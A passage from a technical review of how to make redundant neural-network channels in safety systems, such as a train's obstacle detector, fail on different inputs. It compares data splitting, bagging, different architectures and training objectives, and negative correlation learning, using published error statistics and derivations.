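| EMNIST | Disjoint | 10.3% | 0.58 | 6.4% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Same | 27.8% | 0.74 | 22.6% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR10 | Disjoint | 33.8% | 0.66 | 26.1% | 2.3 |

On EMNIST the joint error rate does not change, since a change of 0.01 in the correlation would by itself shift the estimate by about 0.1 points. On CIFAR10 it rises by about 3.5 points. To avoid this increase, the networks trained on separate data would have needed an error rate below about 30%.

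When channels have low error rates, their joint error rate is roughly ρ × p, the correlation between their errors times the error rate of each channel. Splitting the data therefore lowers the joint error rate only if it divides the correlation by more than it multiplies the individual error rate. On EMNIST it divided the correlation by 1.23 and multiplied the error rate by 1.16, so the two effects nearly cancelled. On CIFAR10 the factors were 1.13 and 1.21, so the error rate rose by more than the correlation fell.

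These numbers do not fit Gottschalk and colleagues' statement that all networks trained on only half the data, so that the pairs with shared data would have no advantage. If they had, a network should be about equally accurate whether its partner saw the same half or the other one. Yet the networks with shared data were 1.5 points more accurate on EMNIST and 6 points more accurate on CIFAR10, far more than the variation between runs. Ordinarily trained letter networks elsewhere in the paper also reach 91 to 92%. The most likely explanation is that the networks with shared data trained on all the data. Another is that one half was much poorer than the other.

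The conclusion about splitting is the same whether the networks with shared data were trained on all the images or only half of them. If they had all the images, the table compares the two options a developer has. If they had half, a developer who does not split the data could train both channels on twice as many images, which would probably lower the joint error rates for shared data below those in the table.

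The multiple in the last column of the table is the measure that Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use in *Picking on the Same Person* for decisions about people, where a joint error means that every decision-maker fails the same person. On three datasets from research on algorithmic fairness, they found that sharing training data reliably raises it. They chose this measure to separate shared failures from accuracy, which suits their question. For an engineer it has the same weakness as the correlation, because in the table it improves on both datasets while the joint error rate improves on neither.

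To check whether difficult images explain the correlation, Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty were the whole explanation, and uncertainty measured it well, the correlation within each group would be close to zero. In the most uncertain group on EMNIST, the correlation was about 0.44 with shared data and 0.27 with disjoint data, and their tests still rejected independence. On the quarter of CIFAR10 images where the networks were most confident, the correlation was at least 0.94 even with disjoint data. Mistakes on those images are the most worrying for a safety system, because neither a confidence threshold nor the second channel is likely to catch them.

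### Halves of MNIST and bootstrap samples

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, without stating how. They trained the same convolutional network on each half and merged the two by adding their outputs. They did this for three versions of the network, which store weights and activations in one or two bits. Their accuracies correspond to these numbers of errors on 10,000 test images:

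| Weight bits / activation bits | First half | Second half | Merged halves | One network, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 58 | 44 | 43 | 42 |
| 1 / 2 | 59 | 56 | 50 | 49 |
| 2 / 2 | 55 | 70 | 43 | 39 |

Doran and Reif consider training on disjoint data promising, because merging two networks that each trained on half the images comes close to the accuracy of one network trained on all of them. But the merged system needs twice the computing and is no more accurate than the single network. When they merged two different versions that had each trained on all 60,000 images, the result made only 34 to 37 errors. These differences are small enough to be partly due to chance.

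They did not count the images that both halves misread, so the experiment gives no joint error rate for split data. It does give a lower bound for shared data. Two versions trained on all the images gave the same wrong digit on 21 to 25 test images, at least half of the errors that the better one made. Independent errors would coincide on about 0.2 images. (Doran and Reif also report that changing the order of the training images did not affect the output. They give no figures, and Jiang and colleagues found the opposite on harder images.)

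Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a milder form of splitting. For each network, the developer draws n images at random, with replacement, from a pool of n images. The chance that a given image is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. Each network is therefore trained on about 63% of the distinct images, and any two networks share about 40% of the pool.

Bagging works well for decision trees, but its results for neural networks are mostly poor. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) reports that bagging made performance worse, and that random starting weights and random data order were enough. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reports no improvement from adding bagging. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also warns that a bagged ensemble may do worse than one network trained on all the data.

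These results concern only the merged answer. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) also reports "oracle accuracy", the share of inputs on which at least one network is right (one minus the joint error rate). Compared with random starting weights alone, bagging lowered the accuracy of the averaged answer and left oracle accuracy nearly constant. This matches the EMNIST result, where the individual networks became weaker and the joint error rate did not change.

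*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to vary the data without discarding any. Each network trains on all the inputs, but the target values, the numbers it has to predict, are simulated separately for each network. With fewer than 5,000 training points, the random targets caused more of the variation between networks than random training did, and their effect remained significant with much more data. Sharing data therefore makes networks most alike when the dataset is small, which is also when losing half of it does the most harm. The experiment measured the spread of numerical predictions, so it provides little direct evidence about shared errors. For images, a comparable method would be to have two teams label every image and train each channel on one team's labels. This takes twice as much labelling, but neither channel loses any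 images.

### Splits by place, time, fleet or labelling team

A split by source can do better than a random one because the two channels no longer have the same gaps, but it can also do worse. Suppose a railway runs equally often in the mountains and on the plain. Channel A learns only from mountain images and errs on 1% of inputs there and 5% on the plain. Channel B learns only from plain images and has the reverse error rates, so each channel errs on 3% of inputs overall. If their errors are independent within each region, both err on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of inputs, compared with 0.0009 if their errors were independent over all inputs. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for this negative covariance.

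Splitting the data by region may still be worse than splitting it at random. If a random split of the same images produced two channels that err on 2% of inputs in both regions, again independently, the joint error rate would be 0.0004. The split by region gives a lower joint error rate only if the randomly split channels err on more than about 2.2%. Its covariance is low partly because it makes each channel worse on the half of inputs that come from the region missing from its training data.

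Splitting the data by labelling team or by camera looks more promising, provided that each part still covers all the places and conditions of use. Both channels then train on every kind of scene, while one team's labelling habits or one camera's defects affect only one channel. Nakkiran and Bansal used random subsets, and neither Gottschalk and colleagues nor Doran and Reif describe trying to keep sources apart, so their results do not establish how well this would work.

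Driving data is also harder to split because images from one journey resemble each other. Gottschalk and colleagues assume, in a calculation about test data, that frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and frames ten metres apart are not. A train at 72 km/h with a camera taking 25 frames a second moves 0.8 metres between frames. If a developer assigns single frames to the two channels at random, each channel gets near-copies of the other's images. Such a split reduces the channels' accuracy only slightly, but it also does little to make them differ. To make the data really disjoint, the developer has to assign each journey as a whole to one channel.

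Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied shared errors of object detectors on simulated driving images. They varied the detector and the camera position, not the training data, but their results show how often similar detectors make the same errors. They counted errors by object, since one missed car does not make a whole image wrong, and included false detections. On average, YOLOv8n alone was wrong on about 19% of the objects in an image. When they added a second detector from the same family, YOLOv5n or YOLOv11n, both detectors were wrong on about 15%. The second detector removed only a fifth to a quarter of the errors, partly because no detector could find some of the objects, a problem that splitting the training data would not fix.

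Disjoint data also does less to make the channels fail differently if both start from the same pretrained network, one already trained on a large general dataset. The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing a pretrained model did not always make failures more alike, but that training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen network consistently made them more alike than retraining the whole network did. Jiang and colleagues expected pretrained networks to disagree rarely, but in most of their tests the disagreement rate still roughly matched the error rate. Developers also seldom split their data. Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, lists training data among the possible sources of diversity, but observes that in practice developers use all the available data to build the best single model.

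## Different architectures and training methods

Even when both channels get all the data, a developer can make them learn from it in different ways. Many rules for telling a clear track from a blocked one fit any given set of training images, and a learning method ends up with one of them. Its inductive bias is its preference among rules that fit those images equally well. Two methods with different biases may agree on the training images and still disagree on some later ones.

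### How the same images can teach different rules

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each unit in the first layer responds to a patch of perhaps 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels. Later layers combine neighbouring patches into larger parts. This design makes local patterns such as fur, bark or gravel easy to learn, wherever in the image they occur. Geirhos and colleagues test how far a network relies on such patterns with cue-conflict images, in which software repaints a picture of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A network that relies on texture classifies this image as an elephant, even though the outline is a cat's.

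A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and each layer computes a new description of each patch from all the others. It learns from data how much weight to give each patch. It can relate the two ends of a fallen tree in the first layer, but because its design doesn't favour neighbouring patches, it needs examples to learn that they usually belong together.

Methods that are not neural networks can ignore the layout of the image. A support vector machine treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and finds the boundary between classes with the widest margin. A random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data, each of which tests one pixel value at a time, and combines their predictions by vote. If the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, both methods would learn essentially the same rule as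 before, but a convolutional network would lose the advantage of its filters.

The training objective also biases which features a network learns, even when the architecture stays the same. A network that learns to sort photographs into labelled categories needs only the features that separate those categories. In contrastive training, a network learns which items belong together, such as two distorted copies of one photograph in Google's SimCLR or a photograph and its caption in OpenAI's CLIP. Captions mention writing, places and occasions that category labels leave out, so CLIP can learn features that training on those labels would not reward.

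Different biases make different errors possible, but they do not guarantee them, since some images are hard for every method.

### Five models on digits and traffic signs

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida trained five models on the same images and counted the errors they shared. The reference model was a small convolutional network, and the others were a random forest, a support vector machine, a "dense" network without convolutions, and an "expanded" network with an extra convolutional layer. The reference network made 109 errors on 10,000 MNIST digits and 130 on 2,520 Belgian traffic signs. The shared errors and correlations in the table were calculated from his published counts and coverage figures.

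| Second model | Digits: own errors | Digits: shared errors | Digits: ρ | Signs: own errors | Signs: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 293 | 82 | 0.45 | 373 | 114 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 0.40 | 294 | 93 |
| Dense network | 155 | 56 | 0.42 | 247 | 106 |
| Expanded network | 89 | 46 | 0.46 | 157 | 75 or 96 |

(Machida's figures for the expanded network on traffic signs contradict each other, hence the two values.)

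If the errors were independent, the reference network and the support vector machine would share about 3 errors on the digits. They share 73. The correlations are all much the same, yet the number of shared errors varies a good deal, because the second models are not equally accurate. Dividing the formula for the joint error rate by the error rate of channel A gives the share of A's errors that channel B repeats. At low error rates this is approximately

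p_B + ρ√(p_B/p_A).

A partner that errs four times as often as A needs half the correlation to be as useful as one that errs equally often. The support vector machine errs almost three times as often as the reference network and repeats 67% of that network's errors. The expanded network has the higher correlation but repeats only 42% of them because it is a better classifier. On the digits, the learning methods that differed most gave the least protection.

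It is hard to say how much of the benefit, if any, comes from architecture, because Machida did not train a second copy of the reference network from different starting weights. On the same digits, Doran and Reif's very similar networks disagreed on up to half of the better one's errors. Machida also tested the reference network on the same digits shifted two pixels to the left. It made 393 errors, but only 70 of them were on digits that it had also misread unshifted. By that count, running the same network on shifted digits covered slightly more errors than using a random forest or a support vector machine did.

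The most useful partner also depends on the class. For images of the digit 0, the dense network misread every image that either of the other two networks misread, so it added nothing. The dense network made no errors on the 45 stop signs, while the reference network made 3 and the random forest made the same 3. These counts are too small to establish much, but they are a reason to measure joint errors separately for the objects that matter most.

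### Convolutional networks make much the same errors

Research on larger image classifiers mostly uses ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that contemporary classifiers largely get the same images right and wrong. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), the share of images on which two models were both right or both wrong was about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent. This excess is twice the covariance of the errors, so two networks that each err on a quarter of the images would have an error correlation of about 0.67.

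Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet by error consistency, the chance-corrected measure that equals ρ when the error rates are equal. On 160 line drawings, networks from the same architectural family were somewhat more consistent with each other, but the highest value, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers. On 1,280 cue-conflict images, CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, had a consistency of 0.71 with an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a ResNet-50.

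So a person would be a far more independent second channel than another convolutional network, at least on these unusual images. The low figure for people also shows that the networks' shared errors do not simply come from images that nobody can classify. But all the networks were trained on the same data, so the effect of similar architectures cannot be separated from the effect of identical training images.

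### Changing the architecture, the objective or the data

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tried to separate these effects by comparing each of 82 ImageNet models with the same base network, a ResNet-50 that classifies about 76.2% of the test images correctly. The models differed from it in starting weights, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. The main comparison uses only models that were 74 to 78% accurate, to keep differences in accuracy from distorting the result.

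The paper reports the disagreement rate as "error inconsistency", and the joint error rates below are calculated from it and the individual error rates. The base network errs on 23.8% of the images. If it were paired with a network that had the same error rate but whose errors were independent, both would err on 5.7% of the images.

| Partner of the ResNet-50 | What differs | Partner's accuracy | ρ | Joint error rate |
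|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 76.2% | 0.77 | 19.6% |
| ResNet-50 with softened labels | Training settings | 76.2% | 0.75 | 19.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Architecture (convolutional) | 75.6% | 0.71 | 18.7% |
| Inception-V3 | Architecture (convolutional) | 77.4% | 0.64 | 16.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture (transformer) | 74.6% | 0.60 | 17.3% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 0.65 | 17.7% |
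| CLIP-S, classifier trained on ImageNet | Objective and data | 75.7% | 0.54 | 15.6% |
| CLIP-L, no ImageNet labels | Objective and data | 76.6% | 0.41 | 12.9% |
| ALIGN, no ImageNet labels | Objective and data | 75.5% | 0.37 | 12.7% |

(ALIGN, like CLIP, learns from pairs of images and text. An appendix also counts the images that neither network classifies correctly: 7,154 for a new seed, 6,246 for a new architecture and 5,192 for new data. The first count should be nearly 9,800 if the accuracies are right, but the order is the same.)

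Even the best of these pairs is far from independent. A second ResNet-50 removes about 18% of the first one's errors, and ALIGN removes 47%. Some of the remaining errors probably come from wrongly labelled test images, which count as errors for every network that classifies them correctly.

The table also explains why changing the architecture made no difference in the small networks of Gottschalk and colleagues. Their two designs differed by only one convolutional layer, which barely changes the inductive bias. On ImageNet, the 17 partners with a different architecture have correlations between 0.60 and 0.71 with the base network, compared with 0.77 for the same architecture trained with a new seed. The only plain transformer has the lowest correlation. The size of the architectural difference therefore matters, but even a large one lowers the correlation by less than 0.2.

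Rosales and colleagues also tested networks with small differences. They took 11 networks of different width and depth from a single "super-network", a large network whose parts serve as smaller ones, and formed all 165 possible trios. Averaging a trio's answers improved on its best member by less than 0.04%. Because the 11 networks shared weights, they were probably more alike than separately trained networks of the same designs.

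Changing only the training objective, as SimCLR does, has about the same effect as changing the architecture. This comparison is weak because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested only two partner models in that category. Geirhos and colleagues mention a study in which convolutional networks trained with and without labels were surprisingly similar.

Differences in training data appear to account for most of the drop in correlation, although the partners trained on other data usually differ in objective and architecture as well. The best evidence is BiT-JFT, a partner outside the main comparison. Like the base network, it learned to predict category labels, but from Google's JFT images instead of ImageNet. Its correlation with the ResNet-50 is 0.36, the lowest that the published figures imply. This is far below the values for the 17 architectures, and neither a contrastive objective nor an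 unusual architecture is needed to explain it.

Training on more data of a similar kind did not lower the correlation. A transformer first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset related to ImageNet, has a correlation of 0.65 with the base network, no lower than that of the transformer trained on ImageNet alone. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP differs because other people collected its data in a quite different way. CLIP-S did better on classes of human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on classes from nature. Networks that differed only in architecture also specialised in different images, but not in recognisable groups of classes. In the Littlewood–Miller model, the difficulty functions of CLIP and the ResNet-50 are high on different inputs, but they do not differ enough to make their covariance negative.

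### Fine-tuning on the same images

Few developers would use CLIP or ALIGN without adapting it to their task, and adapting both channels to the same labelled images makes them more similar. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues test three of these models in two forms. One form picks the category name that best matches the image and has not been trained on ImageNet labels. The other adds a simple classifier trained on those labels. The added classifier raises the correlation with the ResNet-50 from 0.40 to 0.54 for CLIP-S, from 0.41 to 0.50 for CLIP-L and from 0.37 to 0.49 for ALIGN.

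Fine-tuning removes some of the independence that made the outside model attractive, but the joint error rate still falls each time, from 16.9% to 15.6%, from 12.9% to 11.2% and from 12.7% to 11.1%, because the models become much more accurate. Fine-tuning is therefore worth doing.

Recent medical results may reflect the same effect. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared six networks on brain scans: two convolutional networks, two transformers, the self-supervised DINOv2, and MedSigLIP, which learned from medical images and text. Any two gave the same diagnosis on 95.4 to 97.8% of the scans, and no way of combining them was significantly more accurate than the best single network, which was wrong on roughly 4.5% of scans. Since the other networks were no more accurate and any two disagreed on at most 4.6% of scans, any two must both have been wrong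 on at least 2.2%, about ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The shared errors may also arise because some scans do not contain enough information for a diagnosis.

For vision-language models, Bugaud's correlations between families (0.46 to 0.58) lie between those of the ImageNet transformer and the unadapted CLIP-L. A developer also cannot always tell how different two commercial models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of the total. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

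### A weaker partner, and partners that improve together

The benefit of adding a less accurate second channel is the share of inputs that it gets right and the better channel gets wrong. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* calls this share the dominance probability. Among 66 ImageNet models, the more accurate a model was, the more it dominated weaker ones, so they were right on few of the inputs it got wrong.

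Adding a less accurate model can reduce joint errors more than adding a stronger one if the weaker model has learned from different data. CLIP-S without ImageNet labels classifies only 63% of the images correctly, compared with 76% for a second ResNet-50. However, CLIP-S is right where the first ResNet-50 is wrong on 6.9% of all images, while the second ResNet-50 is right in such cases on only 4.3%. The share of images that both models get wrong is therefore 16.9% with CLIP-S and 19.6% with the second ResNet-50.

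Pairing a ResNet-50 with CLIP-S makes the system harder to run. Exactly one of the two channels is right on 27% of images, compared with 8.5% when the partner is a second ResNet-50, and the system needs some way to handle each of these conflicts. If an obstacle detector brakes on any alarm, a weak second channel could cause many unnecessary stops.

A weak partner helps less when the better channel is very accurate. MPL, a Google model trained partly on JFT images, errs on 9.8% of the images. Its joint error rate with the ResNet-50 is about 8.1%, so the ResNet-50 is right on roughly a sixth of the images MPL gets wrong. Averaging the two models' outputs gives 89.0% accuracy, below MPL's own 90.2%. A designer would therefore have to use the ResNet-50 to check MPL's answers rather than give the two models equal weight.

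Two strong channels may share more of their errors than two weak ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* notes that better models become more similar, but its measure does not correct for chance agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* corrects for it and still finds that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Its measure, CAPA, also fixes a weakness of error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing even when they are wrong in different ways.

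For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. For example, if a question has two options and both models give the same one a probability of 0.8, the sum is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. CAPA averages these sums over the questions, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and divides by the largest value this difference could take.

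CAPA's expected agreement assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Real questions often have one tempting wrong option, so some of the similarity that CAPA measures reflects the questions as much as the models. For example, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several of the 15 models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

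At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. This gap may not reflect complementary knowledge, because if each question had four options, 15 models guessing independently at random would include a right answer on 98.7% of them. With few possible answers and many channels, the joint error rate can be low by luck, and the system can't tell which channel was lucky. The same caution applies to joint error rates for detecting an obstacle, where there are only two possible outputs.

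### Networks that rely on different parts of the image

The measures so far compare the networks' answers, while attribution diversity compares the evidence behind them. An attribution method gives every pixel a score for its influence on a network's output. The simplest method, saliency, bases the score on how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. If one network recognises a lorry by its wheels and another by its windscreen, their scores will differ even though both answer "lorry". A tree branch that hides the wheels may then make only the first network fail.

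Rosales and colleagues measured how much the members of an ensemble differed by taking the variance of their scores for each colour value of each pixel, then adding up the variances. They related this total to accuracy in 364 ensembles of three networks, whose members included convolutional networks, transformers and networks designed by automated search.

On clean ImageNet images, averaging the outputs of three networks gave a larger gain over the best of the three when their attribution diversity was higher. The gain was smaller when their answers disagreed more, probably because weak models raise disagreement by making more errors. Attribution diversity, measured as the variance of pixel scores, depends less directly on error rates, so it may be a better guide for choosing ensemble members. The choice of attribution method seems to matter little. On six networks, diversity scores from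 saliency and from integrated gradients, which takes more computation, had an average correlation of 0.998.

Rosales and colleagues tried to increase the attribution diversity of three ResNet-50 networks by subtracting it, multiplied by a weight, from their usual training loss. They tested five weights from 0.001 to 10, but training was unstable. Only the smallest weight allowed progress, up to the 21st pass through the data, and accuracy peaked at 63.7%, compared with about 76% for a single ResNet-50 trained normally. They suspect that the new term conflicts with the ordinary loss.

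Combining different architectures produced more varied wrong answers than training networks to differ. On the ImageNet images that an ensemble got wrong, the variety of its members' answers was scored on a scale where 0 means that all gave the same answer. A trio of different architectures scored 0.51, while trios trained for attribution diversity or for different predictions both scored 0.46. Varied answers make an error easier to detect, but all the members may still be wrong.

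The case for attribution diversity as a safety measure assumes that networks relying on different pixels fail on different images. These experiments did not test that assumption, because Rosales and colleagues report the accuracy of the merged answers, not how often all three members were wrong. They could test it without training new networks by counting the joint errors of the same 364 trios and comparing trios whose members are equally accurate but differ in attribution diversity. The pixel test that Gleirscher and colleagues propose for trains also leaves the assumption untested.

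## Negative correlation learning and other losses that penalise shared errors

A diversity loss is a training term that rewards networks for differing from each other. It makes the difference between channels a goal of training, whereas separate data and different architectures produce it only as a side effect. Most diversity losses derive from negative correlation learning (NCL), which trains several networks together and pushes each one's output away from the ensemble mean. Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed NCL in 1999 to make ensembles more accurate, not to make channels fail on different inputs, which limits how much it can help a redundant system.

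### Why an average benefits from disagreement

Suppose that M networks each predict a number for the same input, such as the distance to an obstacle. Call their outputs f₁ to f_M, the mean of the outputs f̄ and the true value t. Each network's error is the sum of its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

f_i − t = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − t).

Now square both sides and average over the M networks. The cross term, 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − t), averages to zero because the distances from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

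(f̄ − t)² = average of (f_i − t)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

The ensemble's squared error equals the mean squared error of its members minus their mean squared distance from the ensemble output. If the true value is 1 and two networks output 0.6 and 1.2, the ensemble output is 0.9 and its squared error is 0.01. The members' squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each member's output is 0.3 from the ensemble output, so the mean squared distance is 0.09, and 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01.

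Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning*, derive the same identity from a formula that splits an ensemble's expected error into squared bias, variance and covariance. If each of M networks has output variance v and every pair has covariance c, the variance and covariance terms add up to v/M + (1 − 1/M)c. With v = 1 and c = 0.6, this sum is 1 for a single network, 0.64 for ten and never less than 0.6. Adding networks shrinks the variance term toward zero but not the covariance term, which is why researchers wanted networks with negatively correlated outputs. This covariance is between numerical outputs, unlike the error correlation ρ, which is between indicators of whether each network is right or wrong.

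### The NCL penalty

In Liu and Yao's method, network i minimises

½(f_i − t)² + λp_i, with p_i = (f_i − f̄) × (sum of f_j − f̄ over all the other networks).

The first term is the network's own error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty p_i. Because all the networks' deviations from the ensemble mean add up to zero, the other networks' deviations add up to −(f_i − f̄), so p_i equals −(f_i − f̄)². The penalty is never positive, and it decreases as the network's output moves away from the ensemble mean.

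Training follows the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. Zou (2025), in *Self-Error Adjustment*, gives it as

(f_i − t) − λ(f_i − f̄), which is the same as (1 − λ)(f_i − t) + λ(f̄ − t).

In the second form, each network's training signal is a blend of its own error and the ensemble's error. At λ = 0 each network trains alone, while at λ = 1 they all receive the ensemble's error and train like one large network that ends in an average. In the example, λ = 0 gives signals of −0.4 and 0.2, so training raises the first output and lowers the second, both towards 1. At λ = 1 both signals are −0.1, so training raises both outputs and moves the second further from 1.

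The whole procedure is short:

```
start M networks from different random weights
choose λ between 0 and 1

for each batch of inputs x with true values t:
    for i = 1 to M:
        f[i] = output of network i on x
    mean = (f[1] + ... + f[M]) / M
    for i = 1 to M:
        g[i] = (f[i] - t) - λ * (f[i] - mean)
        backpropagate g[i] through network i and update its weights

stop when the error on validation data stops falling
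```

The networks need no connection after training, but during training they have to process the same inputs at the same time and exchange their outputs. A developer therefore cannot combine this procedure with disjoint training data. Separate teams would have to share a training run, and a fault in the shared code could affect every channel.

Liu and Yao's gradient treats the ensemble mean as fixed when a network's output f_i changes, although the mean changes too. A corrected version, NCL*, has the same gradient with λ replaced by γ(1 − 1/M), where γ is the penalty weight in NCL* and M is the number of networks, so the two methods differ only in how the penalty weight is scaled. For ten networks, NCL* at γ = 1 is the same as NCL at λ = 0.9. On fifteen datasets, Zou never found NCL* better than NCL, which fits the smaller range of effective λ that NCL* covers.

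### How far λ can go

With the other networks held fixed, the loss of network i has a minimum only if its second derivative, 1 − λ(1 − 1/M), is positive, so λ must be below M/(M − 1). This limit is 2 for two networks and 1.25 for five. Zou also requires training to reduce the ensemble's error, which gives a tighter limit of (2M − 1)/(2(M − 1)), or 1.5 for two networks and 1.125 for five. The derivation assumes that the average error of the other networks is about equal to that of the whole ensemble, an assumption that is least accurate for small ensembles. In tests that varied λ in steps of 0.1, the practical limit came closer to Zou's value than to M/(M − 1).

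The argument for keeping λ below 1 is simpler. If all the networks are updated at once and their outputs are unrestricted, averaging the gradient over the networks gives f̄ − t, so the ensemble's error shrinks at the same rate whatever λ is. The gradient for each network's distance from the mean is (1 − λ)(f_i − f̄), so that distance shrinks when λ is below 1, stays constant at 1 and grows above 1. With λ above 1, the ensemble's output may therefore look good while the individual networks drift further from the target.

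As λ goes from 0 to 1, its usual range, most of the increase in spread comes near 1. Zou's formula, which assumes that the ensemble's error barely changes with λ, makes the spread proportional to 1/(M − λ(M − 1)). For ten networks, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the spread by 1.8, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies it by another 5.5. Evenly spaced trial values of λ can therefore easily miss the best setting. Zou's alternative trains each network to correct its own error plus k times the sum of the other networks' errors, so the predicted spread rises linearly with k.

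Zou tested these methods on small datasets of 74 to 8,192 examples, with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks. NCL did better than bagging on eight of nine regression tasks and five of six classification tasks. The largest gain in classification was on 208 sonar readings, where accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.7%, while on 6,435 satellite measurements there was no gain (90.8% against 90.7%). Zou's own method did best on every dataset. However, bagging is a weak baseline for neural networks, and NCL was tuned over eleven values of λ while bagging had no comparable parameter to tune. All these results are for the merged output, so they don't show the joint error rate.

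Zhang and colleagues' deep version of negative correlation learning attaches many small predictors to one shared network, each using a different subset of its features, so the ensemble is hardly larger than a single network. They report improvements in counting crowds, estimating age, judging personality from video and sharpening images. An error in the shared layers reaches every predictor, so the predictors are not channels in the sense used for the train.

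### From numbers to classes

Detecting an obstacle or reading a sign is a classification task, and networks usually learn it with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, extend the identity for squared error to any loss that has a second derivative. They approximate the loss near the ensemble output and obtain

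ensemble loss ≈ average member loss − ½ × average of d_iᵀDd_i.

d_i lists the differences between network i's class scores and the ensemble's, and D is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the ensemble output. For squared error, D is 1 and the formula is exact. For cross-entropy with two classes, the spread term is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the ensemble's probability for one class. This factor is 0.25 when the ensemble is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Disagreement therefore has little effect on the loss when the ensemble is confident, although confident shared errors are the hardest to catch with a second channel.

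Buschjäger and colleagues avoid computing D by training on a simpler objective, generalised NCL:

λ × ensemble loss + (1 − λ) × average member loss.

For squared error, substituting the identity turns this into the average member error minus λ times the spread, which is ordinary NCL. Setting λ = 0 trains the networks separately, and λ = 1 trains the ensemble as one network. Several losses that other groups proposed independently are special cases or close relatives.

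They tested the objective on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with ensembles of sixteen networks. The weakest networks stored weights and activations in one bit each, and their merged answer was most accurate at λ = 0.9 and 1.0. For networks with 88,100 ordinary weights, the best values were 0.8 to 0.9, while networks eight times larger did worse once λ passed about 0.7. For every size, a higher λ increased the spread and lowered the average accuracy of the individual networks, even for the small networks, whose merged answer improved.

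In *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) average the networks' probabilities, which makes the identity exact for cross-entropy. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the correct class, the ensemble assigns it 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. The members' losses average 0.916, and their disagreement accounts for the difference of 0.223. To keep the system small, they train eight classifiers on separate parts of one network's final features. On CIFAR-100 this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 77.4% to 79.1%, compared with 78.4% for an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10 the gain was a quarter of a point.

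These gains may not come from disagreement. The training loss as printed adds the divergence between each classifier and the ensemble instead of subtracting it, which would pull the classifiers together. If the experiments used this loss, they did not test whether pushing networks apart helps.

NCL has so far brought no gain in language modelling. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared NCL with ordinary ensembles, whose language models differed only by chance, on predicting text unlike their training data. NCL's results did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary ensembles under any of three measures of the difference between the models' predictions.

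### A good average made of bad channels

Suppose that in the earlier example a prediction counts as wrong if it misses the true value by more than 0.25. The channel that outputs 0.6 is then wrong and the one that outputs 1.2 is right. Training with λ = 1 raises both outputs equally until their mean reaches the true value of 1, which puts them at 0.7 and 1.3. The ensemble's error is now zero, but each channel misses by 0.3, so both are wrong. On this input, training removes the error of a system that averages the channels but causes a system that needs one correct channel to fail.

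The NCL penalty is also weakest where a second channel is most needed, on inputs where both networks make the same error. The term that pushes each output away from the mean is λ(f_i − f̄), so it is proportional to how far that output already is from the mean. If both channels output 0.6 when the true value is 1, the term is zero and the gradient is −0.4 for any λ, as in separate training.

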